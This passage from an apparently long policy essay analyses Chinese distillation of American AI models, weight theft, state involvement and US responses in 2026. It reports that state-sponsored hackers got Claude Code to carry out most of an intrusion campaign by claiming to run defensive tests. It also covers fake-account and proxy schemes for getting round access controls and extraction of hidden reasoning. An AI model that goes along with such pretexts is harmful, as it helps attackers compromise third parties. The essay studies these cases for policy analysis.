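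A reasonable estimate has to rely on other evidence, such as what Chinese hackers can do, how much they would want the weights and how good the defences are. The evidence that a capable state could steal a leading model is fairly strong, since Anthropic itself says no leading developer can yet stop such an attacker. A state that could steal one may still not have done so, because it has limited staff and may prefer other targets.

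The copying campaigns are weak evidence that the companies behind them do not have stolen Claude weights. If Alibaba or Moonshot had the weights of a current Claude model, it would have little reason to send Claude millions of questions through false accounts, because it could question its own copy. The campaigns don't show whether a spy agency has stolen the weights and kept them to itself, perhaps because sharing them with companies would increase the risk of discovery.

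### "Likely with Chinese government awareness"

The strongest official claim about the Chinese state's part in copying by query came in September 2026, when NSA, CISA and FBI said that six companies had copied American models "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is the lowest of the four degrees of state involvement, and it counts only if the government could have stopped the campaign and chose not to. The agencies didn't say that Beijing had ordered the campaigns, paid for them or supplied the accounts.

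The agencies also hedged the claim with the word "likely", which US intelligence standards define as a probability of 55% to 80%. If they used the word in that sense, they thought there was at least a one in five chance that the government didn't know.

The agencies make the claim in their summary and repeat it, about the whole Chinese AI sector, in their section on attribution, but they don't say in either place what it is based on. They may have intercepted messages that they can't publish. Without such evidence, readers can't tell which officials knew or when. "Aware" could describe a city official who heard about one company's false accounts or a minister who receives regular reports on all six.

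In judging whether the Chinese government was aware of the copying, the most important detail is when it knew. The press reported OpenAI and Microsoft's investigation of DeepSeek in January 2025, and Anthropic named three companies in February 2026. By April the Chinese embassy in Washington was publicly denying the accusations, so the government must have known by then at least that Americans were accusing its companies. Awareness in that sense is almost certain but not very interesting. It would be more serious if officials had known the details in late 2024, before anyone in the US complained.

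Some facts make it plausible that the Chinese state knew about the copying earlier. Since August 2023 China has required companies that offer chatbots to the public to use training data from lawful sources, and most of these services need a security review. A regulator that asked where the data came from might have learned that some of it came from Claude. According to the Reuters review of Chinese papers and patents, several institutions linked to the military had also trained systems on American models' answers. If a military laboratory did this itself, then a state body did the copying, which is more involvement than the agencies allege for the six companies. But an institution "linked to the military" can be a civilian university with an army contract.

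The Chinese internet regulator reportedly investigated whether user data from DeepSeek and Moonshot was reaching Anthropic. This suggests the regulator probably hadn't known that the companies were forwarding their customers' requests to Claude, as Anthropic says they were. Other parts of the government could still have known about the rest of the copying.

News reports sometimes overstate these modest claims. Axios wrote in April that the White House had accused "China-backed actors" of copying American models. In its memo, the White House accused actors based mostly in China. Backing implies money or help from the government, but a company can be based in China without getting either.

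### What the companies' ties show

All six companies have to deal with the Chinese government, but their ties to it differ. Funds owned by city governments have invested in Zhipu (Z.ai). The US put Zhipu on a trade blacklist in January 2025, alleging that it had helped to modernise China's military, which Zhipu disputed. A fund owned by the Shanghai government invested in StepFun in 2024. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, met China's premier on the day R1 came out and attended a meeting with President Xi Jinping the next month, but DeepSeek's money came from Liang's hedge fund. A state-controlled fund has held a small stake in an Alibaba subsidiary since 2023. Moonshot and MiniMax raised much of their early money from private companies such as Alibaba and Tencent.

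These ties affect how likely the government is to know how a company gets its training data. An investor with a board seat is more likely to find out than an official who meets the founder at a conference. By that standard, the government is more likely to know about Zhipu's or StepFun's methods than Moonshot's, though the agencies use the same phrase for all six companies. None of the ties shows that an official asked a company to copy an American model.

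China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work, which makes it hard for a company to refuse a request from the intelligence services. People often cite the law to argue that no Chinese company is really private, but it isn't evidence that the government made such a request in any particular case. DeepSeek would have had plenty of reason to copy ChatGPT without any contact from officials, since better answers meant a better product.

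The Chinese government also uses subsidies and public praise to encourage AI companies to catch up with the US. This support encourages progress in AI, but showing that the government encouraged copying would require evidence about the copying itself, such as a grant for collecting Claude's answers or an official's approval of the false accounts.

A more basic difficulty is that Healey designed his scale for cyberattacks, which nearly every government outlaws and is supposed to stop. A customer who breaks Anthropic's training clause may not have committed a crime, and a government doesn't normally police its companies' contracts with foreign suppliers. Beijing would be failing in a recognised duty if it ignored a break-in at Anthropic, but its duty is much less clear if a Chinese company breaches a contract. Stolen credit cards and API keys are different, because using them is a crime and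 the US could ask China to investigate. If the US supplied names and account records and China did nothing, that would be far better evidence of toleration than the advisory's one phrase.

China's commerce ministry calls the accusations groundless. Its denial is weak evidence of the state's role, because a government would probably issue a similar one whether it had directed the campaigns, ignored them or never heard of them. Beijing could weaken the American case by publishing an investigation of the companies named, especially one that dealt with the false accounts and stolen cards.

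### State hackers who use American models

State hackers can also use an American model to attack somebody else, which people often confuse with copying the model or stealing its weights. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group of hackers had used Claude Code, its programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. The hackers told Claude it was doing defensive tests for a security company, and Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work.

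The attacks were serious, but the hackers took data from the organisations they attacked and got only answers of the kind Anthropic sells from the company itself. They did not take its model weights or secrets, and no rival gained training data. There is much stronger evidence of state involvement here than in the copying campaigns, but it is evidence of a different act from copying or stealing a model.

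| Act | Who loses something | What the hackers or copyists get |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | The model's developer | The model |
| Unauthorised distillation | The model's developer | Answers to train another model on |
| Misuse in a cyberattack | The organisation they attack | That organisation's data |

Other states also steal technology by hacking. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes hackers whose activity was consistent with Russian espionage and who used Claude against more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. They stole a drone company's complete software development kit for its vision system and spent several days working out how the system was built. They did not steal any of Anthropic's own technology.

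One group can commit more than one of these acts. While SweetSpecter was phishing OpenAI's employees, it was using OpenAI's models to research software flaws and write code. If the phishing had worked, those models might have helped the group steal from OpenAI. Anthropic described criminals who stole AI API keys from companies they broke into and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, rather than to distil the model.

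The public record of misuse is much fuller than that of weight theft because misuse happens on the developer's own service. Anthropic can read the hackers' requests, close their accounts and publish what it found. It can't do this when an intruder copies a model's weights or a hacker uses another developer's model. According to Lee, the Taiwanese security company TeamT5 saw Chinese state-affiliated groups more than double their attacks after the groups started using DeepSeek and other open-source models for reconnaissance and malware. When hackers run such a model on their own machines, no developer has logs of their requests.

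## Whether copying and hacking call for the same response

Nearly every government outlaws breaking into a company's network, so few people dispute that states should punish someone who steals a model's weights that way. People disagree about whether states should punish large-scale unauthorised distillation just as severely.

### The argument for equal treatment

People who favour equal treatment argue roughly as follows:

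1. Large-scale distillation takes capabilities that cost the developer a great deal to create.
2. The companies that do it rely on deception, such as false identities.
3. It narrows a lead that US export controls are meant to protect, and it spreads capable models without safeguards.
4. Governments should therefore treat it like theft.

The America First Policy Institute comes closest to accepting all of this. It groups distillation with direct theft and sabotage as one "coordinated campaign to steal and subvert American AI technology". Anthropic has argued for all three premises. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a policy paper calling distillation attacks a key challenge in May 2026, during President Trump's trip to China.

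In an April 2026 White House memo, Michael Kratsios called foreign companies' distillation campaigns "acts of malicious exploitation", as Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* reports. But he also called legitimate distillation a "vital part" of creating open models, and he promised only to explore ways to hold the companies accountable.

Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, accepts most of the premises but draws a narrower conclusion. Fedasiuk, a fellow at the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, wants the US to be ready to sanction Chinese companies for industrial-scale fraud, but not for distillation. He thinks a customer that distils Claude under its own name has usually just broken a contract, while one that does it through a network of fake accounts deserves sanctions.

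Representative Pat Harrigan makes a more economic case. In *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026), he says China could stay six to twelve months behind, distil American models for 5% to 10% of what American companies spend, and overtake them if the US market falters. The last step is doubtful, because companies that had mostly copied would have little practice at the research needed to lead. If Chinese companies do plenty of their own research, as Fedasiuk says, they aren't simply staying behind and copying.

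### Whether copying takes anything

Developers sell their models' answers, so it is odd to say that someone who paid for those answers stole them. Sokhansanj argues that distillers never download weights or code and get the same kind of output as any other customer. If breaking the terms of service were enough to make distillation theft, every breach of those terms would be theft.

Fedasiuk replies that developers make access conditional on logins, payment and limits on use. He thinks the secret lies in the model's behaviour across millions of conversations, which someone copying the model can extract only systematically and at scale. That explains why volume matters, but not why behaviour that customers see every day should count as a secret.

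Sokhansanj allows that the case would be different if distillers could get full nonpublic reasoning, but saw no evidence in July 2026 that they had. OpenAI provided some evidence that September, when it described the operation that had extracted protected reasoning from its models. The objection doesn't hold for that operation, because OpenAI doesn't sell customers the text of that reasoning.

Critics also point out that AI companies trained on other people's work without asking. Chen and Zhang quote a post shared by Elon Musk, who runs xAI, that calls Anthropic "guilty of stealing training data at massive scale". Fedasiuk answers that authors sued Anthropic in an American court and got $1.5 billion, while no court will make Moonshot pay Anthropic anything. That may be too strong, since Chinese unfair competition law might cover the false accounts, but he is right that Anthropic would find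 it much harder to collect.

His answer is about remedies, though, and doesn't show that the developers' own training was fair. Sokhansanj worries about rules that would let the leading companies learn from everyone else while stopping others from learning from their models. That worry is a good reason not to give developers ownership of their models' answers, but it does little to justify opening accounts with stolen credit cards.

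### Distillation by American companies

American companies distil each other's models too. According to Sokhansanj, Musk acknowledged in court that xAI had distilled OpenAI's models to some extent, and said that "generally AI companies distill other AI companies". If breaking OpenAI's training clause is theft, xAI may be guilty too, and people who want copying and hacking treated alike would have to say so.

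Fedasiuk avoids this problem by basing his case on deception, which has a good deal of evidence behind it. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in 'Industrial-Scale Campaign'* summarises a House committee report on software that reroutes requests to American models. People had copied and modified two of the software's public code repositories about 11,000 times. On Taobao, a Chinese shopping site, the top listings for unauthorised access to Claude showed 50,000 transactions.

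Many of those buyers presumably just wanted a chatbot. They had no more permission than a company collecting training data, but a punishment designed for industrial copying would hardly suit them. Deception is also wrong whether or not anyone trains a model afterwards. An argument based on deception supports treating these campaigns as fraud, which isn't quite the same as theft of the model.

### The American lead and the missing safeguards

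FDD Action (2026), a US advocacy group, calls distillation a loophole in the chip controls because Chinese companies can distil American models instead of training their own. This overstates how far distillation replaces training, since a student model also needs training, and a leading one needs many chips.

Nobody has shown how much copying has contributed to Chinese models. Fedasiuk expects that ending it would slow Chinese progress but not stop it. Sokhansanj noted that DeepSeek had one of China's most powerful models even though Anthropic had detected little copying by the company. Anthropic later reported far more copying by DeepSeek, which weakens the example, but DeepSeek was a leading developer well before then.

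The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who say that Z.AI had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but hadn't done so. One of them partly attributed the delay to better safeguards against distillation. Z.AI did release GLM-5.4 that month, built on an existing model a quarter of the size. This suggests that copying affects Z.AI's schedule, but one anonymous source isn't enough to show how much.

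Just Security also argues that copied capabilities could pass from Chinese companies to China's army and intelligence services. It cites research suggesting that other Chinese developers pick up these capabilities from published methods and open-weight models. If so, copying may do more harm than the number of exchanges suggests, but sanctions on a few named companies would also do less to contain that harm.

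An essay on Lawfare objects that tighter export controls strengthen the incentives behind the copying. Companies short of resources depend more on the Chinese government and have more reason to follow its priorities. The claim about lost safeguards is plausible but rests on little direct testing.

Both Fedasiuk and Sokhansanj want evidence from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that evaluates AI models. Fedasiuk wants it, or a similar body, to independently verify that a company has carried out an attack. Sokhansanj wants it to study whether distillation materially improves dangerous capabilities and whether open-weight models could provide the same help anyway. A government would need both kinds of evidence before it could justify punishing distillation as severely as weight theft.

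### Who gains from calling it theft

Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang that Anthropic's accusations were an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Tian isn't neutral, since Anthropic later accused SenseTime of training on logged conversations. A centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes the American response as a new round of technology controls "in the name of distillation". Some Americans have similar worries. Fedasiuk thinks that stopping distillation altogether would protect two or three leading developers and hurt everyone else.

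Developers have a commercial interest in calling copying "theft", but the accusation may still be true, just as it may be when a company reports a fraud to the police. That interest is a stronger objection to penalties that rest on the accuser's own analysis, which is the source of most of the public evidence. Fedasiuk's call for independent verification is a reasonable answer to this.

Strict policing would also burden people who haven't copied anything. The Center for Data Innovation's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill* (2026) supports action against large-scale copying but wants changes to the main bill so that it doesn't discourage legitimate research. Just Security expects blacklisting a Chinese developer to require American cloud companies to do more customer screening. Freezing the developer's assets would raise harder questions for American firms that have built products on its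 open-weight models. Chen and Li report that nearly 200 US start-ups have asked their government not to cut off access to such models.

Fedasiuk would limit these costs by treating training on the open internet or on deliberately open models as fair competition. That protects open models fairly well but does less for researchers, who would still face the identity checks and false alarms that come with any serious search for copiers.

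### Measures taken and proposed

| Measure | Act it fits | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| White House memo, April | Copying by query | Partly carried out |
| Presidential memorandum on AI in national security, June | Both | Issued |
| Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | Copying by query | Passed by a House committee, not law |
| AI Cyber Defense Act | Copying by query | Proposed in October |
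| Trade blacklisting and sanctions | Either, if the US can name the culprit | No known use over distillation |
| Rule on remote use of chips | Neither directly | In force since November 19 |
| Antitrust protection for sharing signals | Mainly copying by query | Sought, with no new protection known |
| Chinese countermeasures | Neither; a reply to US penalties | Threatened |

In the April memo, Kratsios promised to share information with AI companies, help them coordinate, develop good defensive practices and explore ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The agencies' September advisory delivered some of that by listing tactics and countermeasures. Uren thought the plan resembled the weak measures the US had used through 20 years of Chinese intellectual property theft, and criticised it for leaving out chip exports. The State Department also sent Beijing a formal protest. The June memorandum,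 which told the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster, also covers protecting leading models from theft and distillation, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would give officials 180 days to identify foreign companies that had carried out extraction attacks, along with the providers of fraudulent accounts. The government would publish a list of attackers, and a committee would vote on adding them to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's trade blacklist. The president could choose whether to freeze their assets. According to Just Security, that discretion is an advantage because a threat the president can withdraw gives China a reason to bargain.

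The official purpose of the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026) is to stop adversaries "extracting key technical features" of closed American models. Those words describe parameter extraction better than distillation, though the bill's supporters clearly have distillation in mind. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 43 to 0 in April, according to The Lobby's bill tracker (*Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). Hansen was still urging Congress to pass it in mid-November (*The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, 2026).

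Just Security had thought the distillation bill might become part of the annual defence bill. According to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to add three measures to the defence bill. Faisal describes all three as chip-export bills, so the distillation bill doesn't seem to be among them. One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.

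Harrigan's AI Cyber Defense Act is milder. It would have NIST write voluntary standards against distillation attacks from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. NIST would first have to define such an attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing of open models, and that definition could be the bill's most useful result.

In practice, the US has punished insider theft more severely than distillation. In October it imposed sanctions over the trade secrets Linwei Ding took from Google. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that sanctions and the Entity List would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation (AsiaOne, *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes*, 2026), but by mid-October the US had blacklisted nobody for it (Zhou, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, 2026). Commerce had restricted seven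 Asian firms by late November, but Nash reports this in connection with diverted chips (*Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, 2026).

Blacklisting a company may not stop it from copying models. Zhipu (Z.AI) was already on the Entity List for other reasons during the copying campaign that Anthropic attributed to it in 2026.

The November chip rule requires licences before Chinese companies can get large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres. It therefore affects what a company can do with the answers after collecting them. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times. The rule would also hinder a thief who wanted to offer a stolen model to millions of people, but not a spy agency running it for a few analysts. The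 Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American developers tightened access to their models at about the same time. It will therefore be hard to tell which restriction caused any later delays.

Developers could find copiers faster by telling each other about suspicious accounts, but competitors who act together against customers risk breaking antitrust law. According to Just Security, narrow sharing of this kind would probably be lawful, but cautious company lawyers will limit it until the government issues guidance. A 2015 law that was due to expire on September 30, 2026 gave companies more protection when they shared information about hacking. Senators also sought a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

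China's commerce ministry threatened "all necessary measures" in July and "resolute countermeasures" in September if the US acted against Chinese companies over distillation. It hasn't said what these measures would be. The threat makes sanctions riskier for the US, so solid evidence against each company matters more.

### Defences that can't replace each other

Even perfect security for a model's weights wouldn't stop someone from copying the model through its API, and perfect API defences wouldn't stop someone from stealing the weights.

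Suppose there is a 60% chance that a rival will usefully distil a model within a year and an independent 10% chance that someone will steal its weights (both figures are invented). The chance of at least one of these is 64% (1 − 0.4 × 0.9). Perfect weight security would lower that only to 60%. Perfect protection against distillation would lower it to 10%, or somewhat more if blocked copiers turned to hacking, as Anthropic expects. The remaining risk would also be the more serious one, because a thief gets the whole model.

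A developer can completely prevent copying through queries by not releasing a model, since outsiders can't query it. If the developer instead limits access to a small group, people may still use the model without permission, as contractors did with Mythos Preview for two weeks. Withholding a model also means giving up the income from selling it, and if the developer trains its public models on the withheld model's answers, copiers may still get some of its abilities through those public models.

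Withholding a model leaves its weights on the developer's servers, where an intruder or insider can still steal them. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones. A law against distillation does almost nothing to protect those models. Preventing their theft depends on weight security, which is reportedly still too weak at both companies to keep out a capable state.

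Penalties also do more harm to a company that distils a model than to a spy agency that steals the weights. The company usually wants to sell the result, so it needs customers, investors and chips, which sanctions can cut off. The agency can keep the weights secret and doesn't depend on sales.

### A million bought conversations

Suppose a Chinese company buys a million logged Claude conversations from a proxy reseller and trains a student model on them. The company has no Anthropic account and has never sent Claude a question. At 2,000 tokens each, the conversations total 2 billion tokens, nearly half of what DeepSeek used to train the models it distilled from R1. Anthropic has accused SenseTime of doing much the same thing.

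If the harm lies in taking costly capabilities and narrowing the American lead, buying a model's answers is as bad as collecting them through false accounts, because the company can train the same student model either way. But the buyer may not have deceived anyone, and the argument for treating copying like hacking relies partly on deception.

Fedasiuk's test doesn't settle the case. He would target a company that sets up networks of fake accounts but not one that trains on the open internet, and the buyer has done neither. His proposal to blacklist distillation middlemen would cover the reseller, as might the House bill's provisions on fraudulent account networks. Sokhansanj's approach would also focus on the reseller, because it targets unlawful access rather than training.

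The fairest test seems to be what the buyer knew. If the buyer gave the reseller a list of problems to put to Claude, it commissioned the copying and should face the same penalty as a company that ran the accounts itself. If a broker sold it old logs as properly licensed data, "thief" is the wrong word, though a careful buyer would have asked where the logs came from. Someone who bought Claude's weights would nearly always fail the same test. Some customers can freely share their conversations, but Anthropic doesn't sell Claude's weights, so a buyer could hardly believe they came from an honest source.

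Developers have little direct power over the buyer. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, calls purchases of third-party conversations an "elusive vector". Anthropic could close the reseller's accounts, but the buyer would already have the million conversations. The chip rule could still make it harder for the buyer to train a large student model, regardless of what the buyer knew about the logs. But it would equally hinder a Chinese company that had paid people to write every example.
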